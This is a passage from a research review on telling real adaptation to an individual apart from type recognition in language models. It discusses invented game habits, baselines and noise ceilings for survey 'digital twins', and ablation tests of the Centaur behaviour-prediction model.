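They should then write down what each kind of predictor would forecast. The table shows the probability each predictor gives to a repeat after the player has won ten times with each move. The memorising predictor assumes the player is one of the two types from the earlier example, who repeat 70% or 30% of their winning moves, whatever the move was. The generalising predictor estimates a separate repeat rate for each move, starting each one from the earlier Beta(6,4) prior.

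| Winning move | Repeats in 10 wins | Population rule | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nar | 9 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| pel | 8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| vosk | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Over these 30 wins, the evidence favours the generalising predictor by about 59 to 1 over the memorising predictor and 22 to 1 over the population rule. Thirty wins take about 90 rounds if she wins a third of them. For the earlier player, who repeated 80% of her winning moves, it took almost 600 rounds for the evidence to favour the generalising predictor by 20 to 1 over her type. An invented habit makes the test much shorter because researchers can choose one that is very different from anything a recogniser would expect.

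Adding a second scripted player who responds to vosk in the opposite way, repeating it 90% of the time, allows Gao and Gao's calculation to be used. After she has made nine repeats in ten wins with vosk, the generalising predictor's forecast for her is 0.75. The forecasts for the two players, 0.35 and 0.75, are −0.62 and 1.10 in log-odds. Half the difference, 0.86, is the part that depends on the players' records, and half the sum, 0.24, is the part common to both players. The population rule and the memorising predictor give practically the same forecast for both players, so for them the part that depends on the records is zero or very close to it.

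The researchers also need the whole learning curve, starting with the forecast before round one. That first forecast matters because models may favour one of the new names for no good reason, just as Gupta and colleagues found a bias towards heads. A recogniser's forecast should settle quickly at a familiar rate, while a learner's should keep moving towards the invented one. The exact Bayesian curve is a useful standard, although models can depart from it in both directions. In *BayesBench*, smaller models often adjusted their forecasts too little as coin flips accumulated, while larger ones often became too confident. The smaller models' curves could also differ visibly depending on whether the flips arrived one per message or all together, so the format should stay the same throughout.

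Researchers can check whether a simple counting program finds the habit in the same record, as in Wang and colleagues' study. If it can't, the test may be impossible. They can also shuffle the player's responses among the situations, which keeps her move frequencies but destroys the habit, much as Fang and colleagues' random code did. A model that has learned the habit should do worse on the shuffled record. *RevengeBench* (2026) suggests a further check by requiring models to reconstruct another player's hidden strategy as a runnable program, which researchers can inspect and test in new situations.

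A model that passes can learn a habit of this complexity from this much play. It may still have relied on type recognition when predicting a real player, especially one close to a familiar type. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails on this habit may still be able to learn a simpler one. For example, a predictor that tracked only one overall rate for the scripted player would keep forecasting 0.60 after every win, but it could adapt well to someone who repeated more often than most people. The test should therefore include several habits of varying complexity.

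### When the prompt triggers recall

A model has nothing to recall about an invented player, but a few indirect facts can be enough for it to recall what it has learned about a famous person. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave language models harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life without naming him. One answer said that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. They then asked for the speaker's name, home town, parents' names and year of birth. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15.

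This is a case of prior exposure, because the facts in the prompt identified someone already represented in the model's training data. The model could name the town when the prompt mentioned only the border region, so it must have got the name from that data. Without this evidence, the result would look like very fast adaptation to a person, since the prompt clearly changed the output and the new answers fitted one individual much better than other people of his time. The same method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that it works only when the training data contains a coherent and widely represented character.

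*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used a similar method with 15 historical characters, ten real people and five general types such as an Athenian chronicler. On average, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in 10% of answers after six facts, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. These averages combine very different results. The rate reached 80 to 100% for the more famous characters but stayed at zero for more obscure ones. An average curve can rise smoothly, as it would with gradual learning, even if the model suddenly recognises some people and never recognises others, so researchers should plot each person's curve separately.

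Sturgeon and colleagues also found signs of type recognition. They used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states, to score how strongly the model treated various statements as true. Biographical facts lowered the scores of false statements, but less so for false beliefs that the character would have held, such as Darwin's belief in the luminiferous aether. In Llama, this difference was 0.88 with facts about the right character, 0.67 with a mixture of facts about the other characters and 0.33 with unrelated encyclopedia facts. Much of the effect therefore came from the general setting of a historical life. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive difference.

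The safest way to rule out recall from training data is to test the model on people who left no public record. For a well-known person, researchers could instead alter the record they give the model so that it contradicts the person's real habits. If the altered record shows a famous chess player repeatedly avoiding an opening she was known for, and the model still predicts that opening, the model is probably relying on its training data.

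### The ability to learn also came from training

Someone could object that a model that learns an invented habit is still only recognising something, because training gave it the ability to pick up patterns from a prompt. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that a model might map new patterns back to concepts from its training, which they say could count as "an advanced form" of task recognition.

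A model's ability to learn new patterns does depend on its training. Raventós and colleagues' networks could solve new tasks only after sufficiently varied training. Gao and Gao examined OLMo-2 models saved at different points in training and found that they learned to copy a repeated label before they learned to choose a label by the kind of sentence it followed. The model with a billion weights never developed the second ability and never learned the task. Training also determines a model's prior and which kinds of pattern it can detect, so no model can learn every possible habit from every record.

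None of this shows where the information about a particular player came from. In one of Gao and Gao's experiments, the model had to label sentences with nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar". When they swapped the two words throughout the prompt, the model's preferred answer reversed, although its weights were the same. The model had learned in training how to look up a matching example, but it could only learn from the prompt that "foo" meant a pleasant experience. Similarly, a doctor learns at medical school how to question and examine people, but still has to find out from each patient where it hurts. Whether a system has adapted to a person doesn't depend on how it acquired the ability to use evidence about them.

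A stronger version of the objection, that training contains so many patterns that every invented habit is already among them, becomes less plausible as the habits become more complicated. The nine types in the earlier example cover only a single repeat rate. If a player has a separate rate in each of nine situations, covering every combination takes 9⁹ types, or about 387 million. Raventós and colleagues found the same problem in regression. When they increased the number of inputs from eight to 32, a memorising predictor with about a million tasks fell further behind the best method for new tasks, while the trained networks stayed close to that method. If a model instead stores rates for each situation separately and combines them as needed, it can produce combinations that no one in its training data showed and choose them to fit the player's record, which is what a generalising predictor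 does.

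## Comparing the model with a forecast of the average person

An invented habit shows what a model can learn, but most claims about imitation concern real people, whose habits and opinions researchers can't choose. In survey research, these claims are about "digital twins", language models that are given information about a real person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Developers usually judge a twin by how close its answers are to the person's own. But people answer many questions in similar ways, so a forecast of the average person also comes close.

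*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) measures a digital twin's accuracy as 1 minus its error, where the error is a fraction of the largest possible error. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 0.833. By this measure, random answers to the questions in the paper's "megastudy" of 19 studies had an accuracy of 0.629. A twin with an accuracy of 0.75 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and may not have used any of the information it received about the person.

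### Four parts of an answer

An answer can be split into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

An item is a single question, and the item mean is the average human answer to it. The other three parts add up to the person's deviation from that average. The person signal is how far above or below average she tends to answer across all questions, perhaps because she readily agrees with whatever she reads. The person-by-item signal is whatever is distinctive about her answer to a particular question, beyond that general tendency. Noise is the part that would change if she answered the same question again a few weeks later.

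The table shows one person's invented answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Statement | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy horror films | 50 | +5 | +25 | −5 | 75 |
| I like spicy food | 60 | +5 | −30 | +5 | 40 |
| Most people can be trusted | 45 | +5 | +5 | +10 | 65 |
| I plan far ahead | 55 | +5 | 0 | −10 | 50 |

A program that always predicts the item mean misses her answers by 25, 20, 20 and 5 points. Its average error is 17.5 points, so its accuracy is 82.5%, although it would make the same four predictions for anyone else. A program that used the exact values of both her signals would be wrong only because of noise. Its accuracy would be 92.5%, so complete information about her as an individual adds only ten points to this score.

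In these terms, the scripted rock-paper-scissors player in the previous section had a person signal of zero but a large person-by-item signal.

### A baseline that ignores the person

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins that other researchers had built with a very simple baseline. For each answer, the baseline predicts the average answer that other participants gave to the same question. They used four datasets:

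- Twin-2K-500, in which 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions about themselves, some of them twice.
- The megastudy, which put new questions to people from the same pool.
- SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The model tested here, Socrates, had been through fine-tuning on 170 of them, and the test used the other 40.
- ANES, a survey about the 2016 US election.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Squared correlation with people's deviations |
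|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |

The definition of accuracy varies between datasets, so the figures are only comparable within a row. The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points, so an accuracy in the seventies doesn't require any knowledge of the individual. The item mean had an advantage because it used other people's answers to the question it was predicting, which the models usually didn't have. A twin could still be useful for a question that nobody has answered yet.

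For the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human item mean from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then calculated the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations. A program that predicts the item mean for everyone gets no credit on this measure, because all its deviations are zero. The models scored between 1.8% and 10.8%. The highest score came mostly from two questions, on party identification and political ideology. On patriotism, the model with that score had a squared correlation of 0.05%.

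Correlations this small might be due to chance, so Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the megastudy predictions 10,000 times, giving each participant the predictions for someone else in the same study. The squared correlation fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. The predictions therefore contain a small but real person-specific signal.

This check doesn't distinguish adapting to a person from recognizing their type. A random reassignment may give a 60-year-old conservative the predictions for a 25-year-old liberal, and the score would then fall even if the predictions reflected only each person's type. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10% with no information about the participants, 2.19% with demographic details, and 4.44% with each person's full survey record. About half of this small signal was therefore available from demographic details that many people share. A stricter check would swap predictions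 or records between similar people, as researchers have tried with histories in choice tasks.

### How much of the rest is noise

A low score might also mean that participants answered inconsistently. If they answered largely at random, even a perfect model of them would score poorly. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given this inconsistency.

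Estimating the ceiling requires the same people to answer the same questions twice. In Twin-2K-500, they did so for 49 of the questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed, typically about four weeks apart. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the two sets of deviations share only their stable part, and the correlation between them is

r = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

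The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. No predictor can explain the noise, which makes 61.2% the highest possible squared correlation. The model's 5.28% is about 9% of that maximum, so most of the variance it missed was stable.

People's own earlier answers are a useful comparison, but they explain only 37% of the variance in their later answers (a correlation of 0.612), because both sets of answers contain noise. A model that perfectly captured a person's stable opinions would avoid the noise in the earlier answers, so it could predict the later ones better than the earlier answers do.

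The stable part was mostly specific to particular questions. The person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and the person signal for 6.4. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's earlier answers predicted 58% of the person-by-item signal.

The model didn't have those earlier answers, and much of the information it did have was unrelated to the questions, so its performance varied. On ten questions about support for various policies, it recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions from other tasks, it recovered 0.4%, although people's answers to both sets of questions contained a similar amount of stable person-by-item signal.

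Missing information probably isn't the whole explanation. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model, a ridge regression, to the records behind the twins. It explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the megastudy, while the language models explained 5.28% and 4.44%. The comparison isn't equal, because the regression could learn from other participants' data how the records related to each question. Still, the records evidently contained information about individuals that the language models didn't use.

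### Why fine-tuning produced more varied but less personal answers

Digital twins tend to resemble one another more than people do. In the megastudy, the standard deviation of GPT-4.1's predictions for a typical question was 63% as large as that of human answers. After Peng's team fine-tuned the model on participants' earlier survey answers, the figure rose to 93%. This wider spread did not come with a gain in individuality, since the person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31% of the variance in deviations to 1.71%. In Twin-2K-500, the signal fell more steeply for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1-mini, from 5.67% to 0.52%.

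Variety and individuality can come apart because the spread of a set of answers doesn't depend on who gave them. If researchers shuffle a twin's predictions among participants, the spread stays exactly the same but the information about individuals disappears. Adding variation that has nothing to do with the person even lowers the squared correlation, which is

(covariance of predictions and answers)² / (variance of predictions × variance of answers)

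A rise in spread from 63% to 93% multiplies the variance of the predictions by (93/63)², or about 2.2. If the covariance stays the same, the recovered signal should fall from 4.31% to about 2.0%, close to the 1.71% that Ahn and colleagues measured. This rough calculation suggests that fine-tuning mainly made the megastudy predictions more varied without making them better match the actual differences between people.

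Fine-tuning can also improve predictions for the studies used in training but not for new ones. The squared correlation between the predictions of one version of Socrates and people's deviations was 7.57% on the 170 experiments it had trained on and 0.73% on the 40 new ones. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not fine-tuned on either group, the figures were 1.50% and 1.77%. Some of the 7.57% may be due to prior exposure, since the training data included participants' answers from those experiments.

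### Why studies of digital twins seem to disagree

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) had reported a much more encouraging result. It gave language models interviews with 1,052 people. The models then reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

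The megastudy seems to contradict this. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions, and Peng and colleagues tested it on 164 outcomes from new studies. They also tested twins with only 14 demographic details and twins with no personal information.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
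| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics alone, but it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues give an example of how that can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographics answer 3 for both, and twins given full records answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point on average, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

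Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Dividing a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency doesn't remove the item mean's contribution. The Twin-2K-500 paper reported that its twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% and the item mean 92.6%.

Correlations can hide the same problem. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people, separately for each outcome. They note that the interview study's much higher correlations were calculated across questions, separately for each person. The item mean can correlate well across questions because some questions get higher answers from nearly everyone. In the megastudy, the average correlation with a participant's answers across questions was 0.415 for item means and 0.350 for the twin.

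The choice of score doesn't explain everything, though. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a November 2026 version of the interview study by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), adds the missing baseline and uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In this version, a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly, so the natural baseline is the most common answer to each question.

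| Prediction of General Social Survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these twins was 92% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but always choosing the most common answer would have reached 75%. The 20.2-point gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency is more informative. The twin with both kinds of information closed 13.5 points of that gap, or about two-thirds, while the demographic twin closed only 1.1.

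Park and colleagues also compared the twins with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the real person on 61%. Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. Comparing these richer twins with a demographic simulation directly tests whether they capture more than the person's demographic type. They agreed with the person more often than with that simulation, but only by 3.6 percentage points.

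Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how closely the information about a person relates to the questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially duplicated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. They contained much less information about how someone would divide money in an economic game. On five such games, the twins with interviews and survey answers did no better than the sample mean, although they had predicted people's attitudes well. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the sample mean and 0.21 for people's own repeated choices.

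Other studies support this explanation. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins from a German household panel with more than 900 answers per person and tested them on other panel questions. The best average correlation across people was 0.590, about three times the megastudy's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used Twin-2K-500 to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The information most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, and demographics alone worked less well. On reasoning and decision tasks, the correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, even though the best models were about 72% accurate overall.

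The results on fine-tuning differ for a similar reason. Park and colleagues raised the accuracy of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. With demographics in place of the interviews and surveys, accuracy reached only 62.2%. Fine-tuning therefore helped when the model could learn how detailed information about people relates to the test questions. In the megastudy, the model was trained and tested on different questions.

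The choice of model may also matter. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting deviations in the megastudy, but both are older than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Descriptions and social media posts

Many twins are built from much less information than an interview or a long survey provides. The usual method is a persona prompt, which describes the person and asks the model to answer accordingly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested persona prompts on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The study added questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available, before each transcript and measured how this changed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the participant's responses.

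The descriptions had almost no effect, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations depending on the model. The effect was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour. One possible reason is that a transcript also contains the participant's earlier responses, which may already have provided any useful information in the description. The result is strong evidence against relying on persona prompts, but it doesn't show that the models failed to adapt to the participants in other ways.

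Longer descriptions of a person can make predictions worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that personas consisting only of age and gender predicted user behaviour in marketing tasks with 61.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 52.7% with detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% with detailed profiles written by experts.

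In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave models the Facebook posts of 125 users and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. They tested GPT-4 and three small open models, all old by then. For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for a random draw from the general population's scores. This difference doesn't show that the posts helped, because two of the small models had an error of only 0.47 without reading any posts.

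A random draw is also a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, its average error is √2 times that of always predicting the mean. Always predicting the mean would therefore reduce the average error from 0.68 to about 0.48, assuming the users resembled the general population.

Di Cursi and colleagues then grouped users by score. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. A model that rates nearly everyone as fairly open would be expected to produce this pattern in a group whose median score was 4.25 out of 5. The average error was low mostly because high scores were common.

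Adding the posts can reduce a model's error even if the model hasn't adapted to the person. With posts, Llama 3.1's error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, but Gemma's was 0.57 without any posts. The posts may only have improved Llama's guess about people in general.

### How to run the comparison

The baseline should come from other people's answers to the same question, so that the person's own answer doesn't affect it. It should be the mean if the score uses squared errors, the median for absolute errors and the most common answer for exact matches, because these are the best constant predictions for those scores. If participants received different versions of a question, each version needs its own baseline. In the megastudy, twins with no personal information still had a correlation of 0.080 with people's answers because of differences between versions. A second baseline should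 use only the person's demographics or other type, to test whether the model's predictions reflect only that type.

Estimating the noise ceiling requires at least some participants to answer the same questions twice. The estimate applies only to those questions and to the length of time between the two rounds. Ahn and colleagues had no repeated answers for the megastudy, so they assumed that its participants were as consistent as those in Twin-2K-500.

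Researchers can then correlate predictions with answers across people, separately for each item, and compare the correlations with both the baselines and the ceiling. They should also report the size of the errors, because a twin that adds 20 points to everyone's answer would still have a perfect correlation. They should analyze results for people far from the average separately, as in the study of Facebook users. To test whether any remaining signal is about the individual, they can reassign predictions among people of the same type.

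The same comparison works for games if each situation counts as an item. After a win with rock, for example, the item mean is how often people in general play rock again. Researchers can estimate how consistent players are by comparing their repeat rates in odd-numbered and even-numbered wins. For the earlier player who repeats 80% of her winning moves, the population rule's NLL was 0.59 per win. The noise ceiling is 0.50, the score of a forecaster that always gives her true rate. A program that scores 0.58 does much better than a coin flip, which scores 0.69, but it closes only about an eighth of the gap between the population rule and the noise ceiling.

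## Removing parts of the input to see what the model uses

A model that beats the item mean must be using something in its input, but the score doesn't show which part. Researchers can test this directly through ablation, in which they delete or disguise one part of the input, run the model again and measure how much worse its predictions become. The most detailed ablations of a model that predicts people's choices came out of a dispute about Centaur, whose critics argued that it could make its predictions without information about the experiments it was supposed to model.

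### Centaur and the shortcut charge

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. (Its successor, Psych-201, was used to test persona prompts.) Each record describes one participant's session in English, starting with the instructions and then giving, for each trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened. The model was trained only on predicting the keys, so it learned to predict each one from everything before it. Centaur usually predicted the choices of participants it hadn't been trained on better than the cognitive models psychologists had written for each task.

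That comparison gave Centaur an advantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists normally fit a cognitive model to each participant and test it on the rest of that participant's choices. The comparison instead used cognitive models with the same settings for everyone, while Centaur had each participant's earlier choices in its prompt. Centaur could have won by adapting to people, by copying their recent choices or by making better use of the task.

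In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from dependencies between successive choices. Oh and Gobet (2026) document what Xie and Zhu removed from the prompts in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. One task was a gambling game with 30 options, where neighbouring options pay similar amounts. Xie and Zhu deleted its purpose, payoffs and feedback, leaving little more than the permitted responses and the choices. In another task, people judge a quantity from several cues, and deleting the cues left only a sequence of numbers. Centaur could still beat the cognitive models with no task in the prompt. In other tasks, Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices instead, and Centaur underperformed.

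In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompts of four tasks in three ways. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the keys, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when only the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the keys were left. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. However, each change made its predictions significantly worse, so it had been using some of the removed text.

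The misleading order is a weaker test than it looks, because the record that followed it showed the participant pressing other keys as well. Anyone trying to predict that participant should have disregarded the order. The cognitive model can also be easy to beat. In one of the four tasks, people accept or reject trees for two gardens, and Oh and Gobet list a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.91 for the cognitive model, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing evenly between the two answers.

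### Four channels

To make the charge testable, Oh and Gobet divided the prompt into four channels: the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw, including on the coming trial), the feedback and the choice history. They then distinguished two versions of the charge. In the stronger version, the choice history alone is enough for full accuracy. In the weaker version, a model also needs the layout of the trials to find the choices, but does not use what the trials contain.

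They fine-tuned their own small models on Psych-101 and ran the ablation on eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. These models predicted new participants about as well as Centaur did. Each prompt came in four versions, which look like this for the gardening task:

- **Original:** the full instructions, followed by trials that give each tree's leafiness, its branchiness, the garden, the key pressed and the points.
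- **Instructions removed:** the same trials with nothing before them.
- **Content masked:** a list of the permitted keys, then trials such as "You see a tree. You press I and get some points."
- **History only:** the list of permitted keys, then "You press I" and so on.

The measure of damage is retention:

R = (ln k − NLL ablated) / (ln k − NLL original)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the NLL from guessing evenly among them. R is 1 if the deletion leaves the NLL unchanged and 0 if it leaves the model no better than guessing. Suppose there are two options and removing the instructions raises the NLL from 0.45 to 0.49. Since ln 2 is 0.693, R is 0.203/0.243, or about 0.84.

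Oh and Gobet found the same average when they removed the instructions, across the eight models and 27 experiments with a fixed number of options. Average retention fell to −0.12 when they masked the content and to −0.26 when they left only the history. A negative value means that a model did worse than if it had given every option equal probability, because it gave too much probability to wrong answers. The content of the stimuli and feedback accounted for 75.7% of the total loss, the instructions for 12.5% and the layout for 11.7%. Oh and Gobet concluded that neither version of the shortcut criticism holds.

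### What the average hides

Oh and Gobet also ran the four versions on Centaur itself, and those results are less clear. The first four rows of the table are the tasks that Liu and Ding used. The last column applies the retention formula to the history-only scores.

| Task | Even guessing | Full prompt | Content masked | History only | Cognitive model | R, history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
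| Gambling with 30 options | 3.401 | 1.82 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 0.49 |
| Judging from several cues | 2.197 | 1.14 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 0.24 |
| Gardening | 0.693 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Multi-task reward learning | 1.099 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| Two-step spaceship task | 0.693 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.60 | −2.52 |

In the gambling task, Centaur lost half of its advantage over guessing when only the history remained in the input, but it still beat the cognitive model. Xie and Zhu's result is therefore compatible with Oh and Gobet's. In the gardening task, Centaur beat the cognitive model even when the input contained no useful information.

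The spaceship task shows how retention can fall so far below zero. On each trial, participants see one of two pairs of spaceships and choose a spaceship from that pair. The masked prompt lists four permitted keys and no longer shows which pair is on offer, so even an ideal forecaster would usually have to spread its probabilities over more than two keys. Guessing evenly among the four keys scores 1.39. Centaur scores 1.23, which is better, but the formula counts it as far worse than chance.

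Five of the 27 experiments, including three versions of this task, have history-only values below −1, which lowers Centaur's average to about −0.24. The other 22 average 0.39. The median over all 27 is 0.24, so in a typical experiment, past choices alone preserve about a quarter of Centaur's advantage over guessing. They don't preserve all of it in any experiment, so the stronger version of the charge is wrong.

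### Where the evidence about a person is

A model that adapts to a person within a session has to use that person's past choices. Everyone in an experiment reads the same instructions, and the experimenter usually decides what they see, so without the choices the model would have almost nothing to distinguish one participant from another. The exceptions are experiments in which feedback or later questions depend on earlier answers, because the feedback or questions then also contain some information about the person. Whether a model that relies on past choices can be a model of cognition is a separate question.

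The keys alone can reveal very little about someone, though. If researchers delete the results of the rounds for the rock-paper-scissors player who repeats 80% of her winning moves, the record still contains every move she made, but not which moves followed a win. In the gardening task, a list of acceptances and rejections can't show that a participant prefers leafy trees. Masking the content therefore removes evidence about both the person and the task, so the 75.7% loss doesn't show that the models relied on information about the task instead of the person.

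To test for adaptation, researchers would remove the person's choices from the prompt and keep everything else. None of Oh and Gobet's four versions does this. Xie and Zhu came closest, with a task in which people choose between options with several attributes. They kept the full task and had Centaur predict each choice in isolation.

Even a clear loss of accuracy in such a test could come from type recognition. Without the 80% player's record, a model can only give her the population's forecast, which has an NLL of 0.59. Removing the record would therefore raise the NLL from 0.50 to 0.59 for a model that had learned her true rate, and from 0.53 to 0.59 for a model that had only placed her in the 70% type. If her choices came in streaks, a model that copied her last response would also get worse.

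### Baselines for local copying

Local copying can score well when people tend to stick with a choice. If participants repeat their previous choice 95% of the time, a rule that always gives that choice a probability of 0.95 has an average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.20, far below the 0.69 for guessing between two options.

Researchers should therefore compare a model with simple rules of this kind. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, a follow-up by one of Centaur's original critics, uses four:

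- the overall frequency of each option;
- a "stay" rule, which repeats the last choice with a fitted probability;
- a transition table, which gives the probability of each next choice after each previous one;
- a lag rule, which looks back a fixed number of trials.

Xie tested these four simple rules on simulated players who chose among four options with drifting payoffs. Three kinds of neural network, trained on the choices without the payoffs, beat all four rules at every setting. A model can therefore extract more information from a choice history than these rules do. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks inferred the hidden payoffs from the choices or found some other regularity.

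What the comparison shows depends on whose data the table comes from. Xie fitted the baselines to other simulated players, so they contain nothing about the player being predicted except her recent choices. If a model fails to beat them, that is evidence against a claim that it has adapted to her. A table fitted to her own earlier moves, and updated after each round, is already a simple form of adaptation to her, so failing to beat it only suggests that the model has learned nothing beyond her simplest habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a personal table has nine entries and only about ten observations per row after thirty rounds, so it should start from the population's table, as the generalising predictor does.

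Another check is to let the model make a whole series of choices itself. Namazova and colleagues used a game with two options, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and swapped these rates after 50 trials. A stay rule predicted a simulated learner reasonably well, missing mainly the point where the learner switched options. When playing by itself, the rule tended to repeat the same option indefinitely. Centaur predicted the learner better than the original Llama did, but its own choices shifted less clearly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. We would expect this if copying contributed to Centaur's predictions, but it isn't proof, because a model that plays alone also has to continue from its own mistakes, which never happens when it predicts from a human record.

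### Changing the order of the record

A rule that copies the last choice depends on the order of the earlier trials. Oh and Gobet tested for this by shuffling those trials 50 times for each forecast and measuring how much the forecast varied.

In the first task, 768 people picked the odd one out of three objects. The experiment drew each set of objects independently and gave no feedback, so the order of earlier trials did not affect the next answer. Shuffling those trials hardly changed the fine-tuned models' forecasts. In the second task, 1,295 people chose between amounts of money available at different times, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the forecasts here, which Oh and Gobet regard as correct because it produced sequences that the experiment could never have generated.

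The first result is evidence against local copying in that task, since the last key pressed would often have differed between shuffles. It fits person-specific adaptation, because a forecast based on counts, such as the earlier (6 + k)/(10 + n), is the same in any order. But it fits the population rule equally well, because that rule doesn't use the record. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to remove the earlier trials, as well as shuffling them, and see whether the predictions got worse. The second result is also ambiguous, since a model might react to shuffled offers because it copies recent answers or because the sequence is unusual.

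In rock-paper-scissors, each shuffled unit should pair the result of a round with the player's next move, so that shuffling preserves her habit.

### Strange prompts and single sessions

Masked prompts are unlike anything the models saw during fine-tuning, so when predictions get much worse, part of the reason may be that the text is strange. Oh and Gobet found signs of this. In the Iowa gambling task, in which people choose among four options, the models' average retention was 0.63 without the instructions and 0.87 when the content was masked as well. In two other experiments, retention was higher when the trials' text was removed than when it was masked (0.42 against 0.20, and 0.57 against 0.37). Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may treat a placeholder such as "some points" as a real value, or treat a full trial as part of the wrong task.

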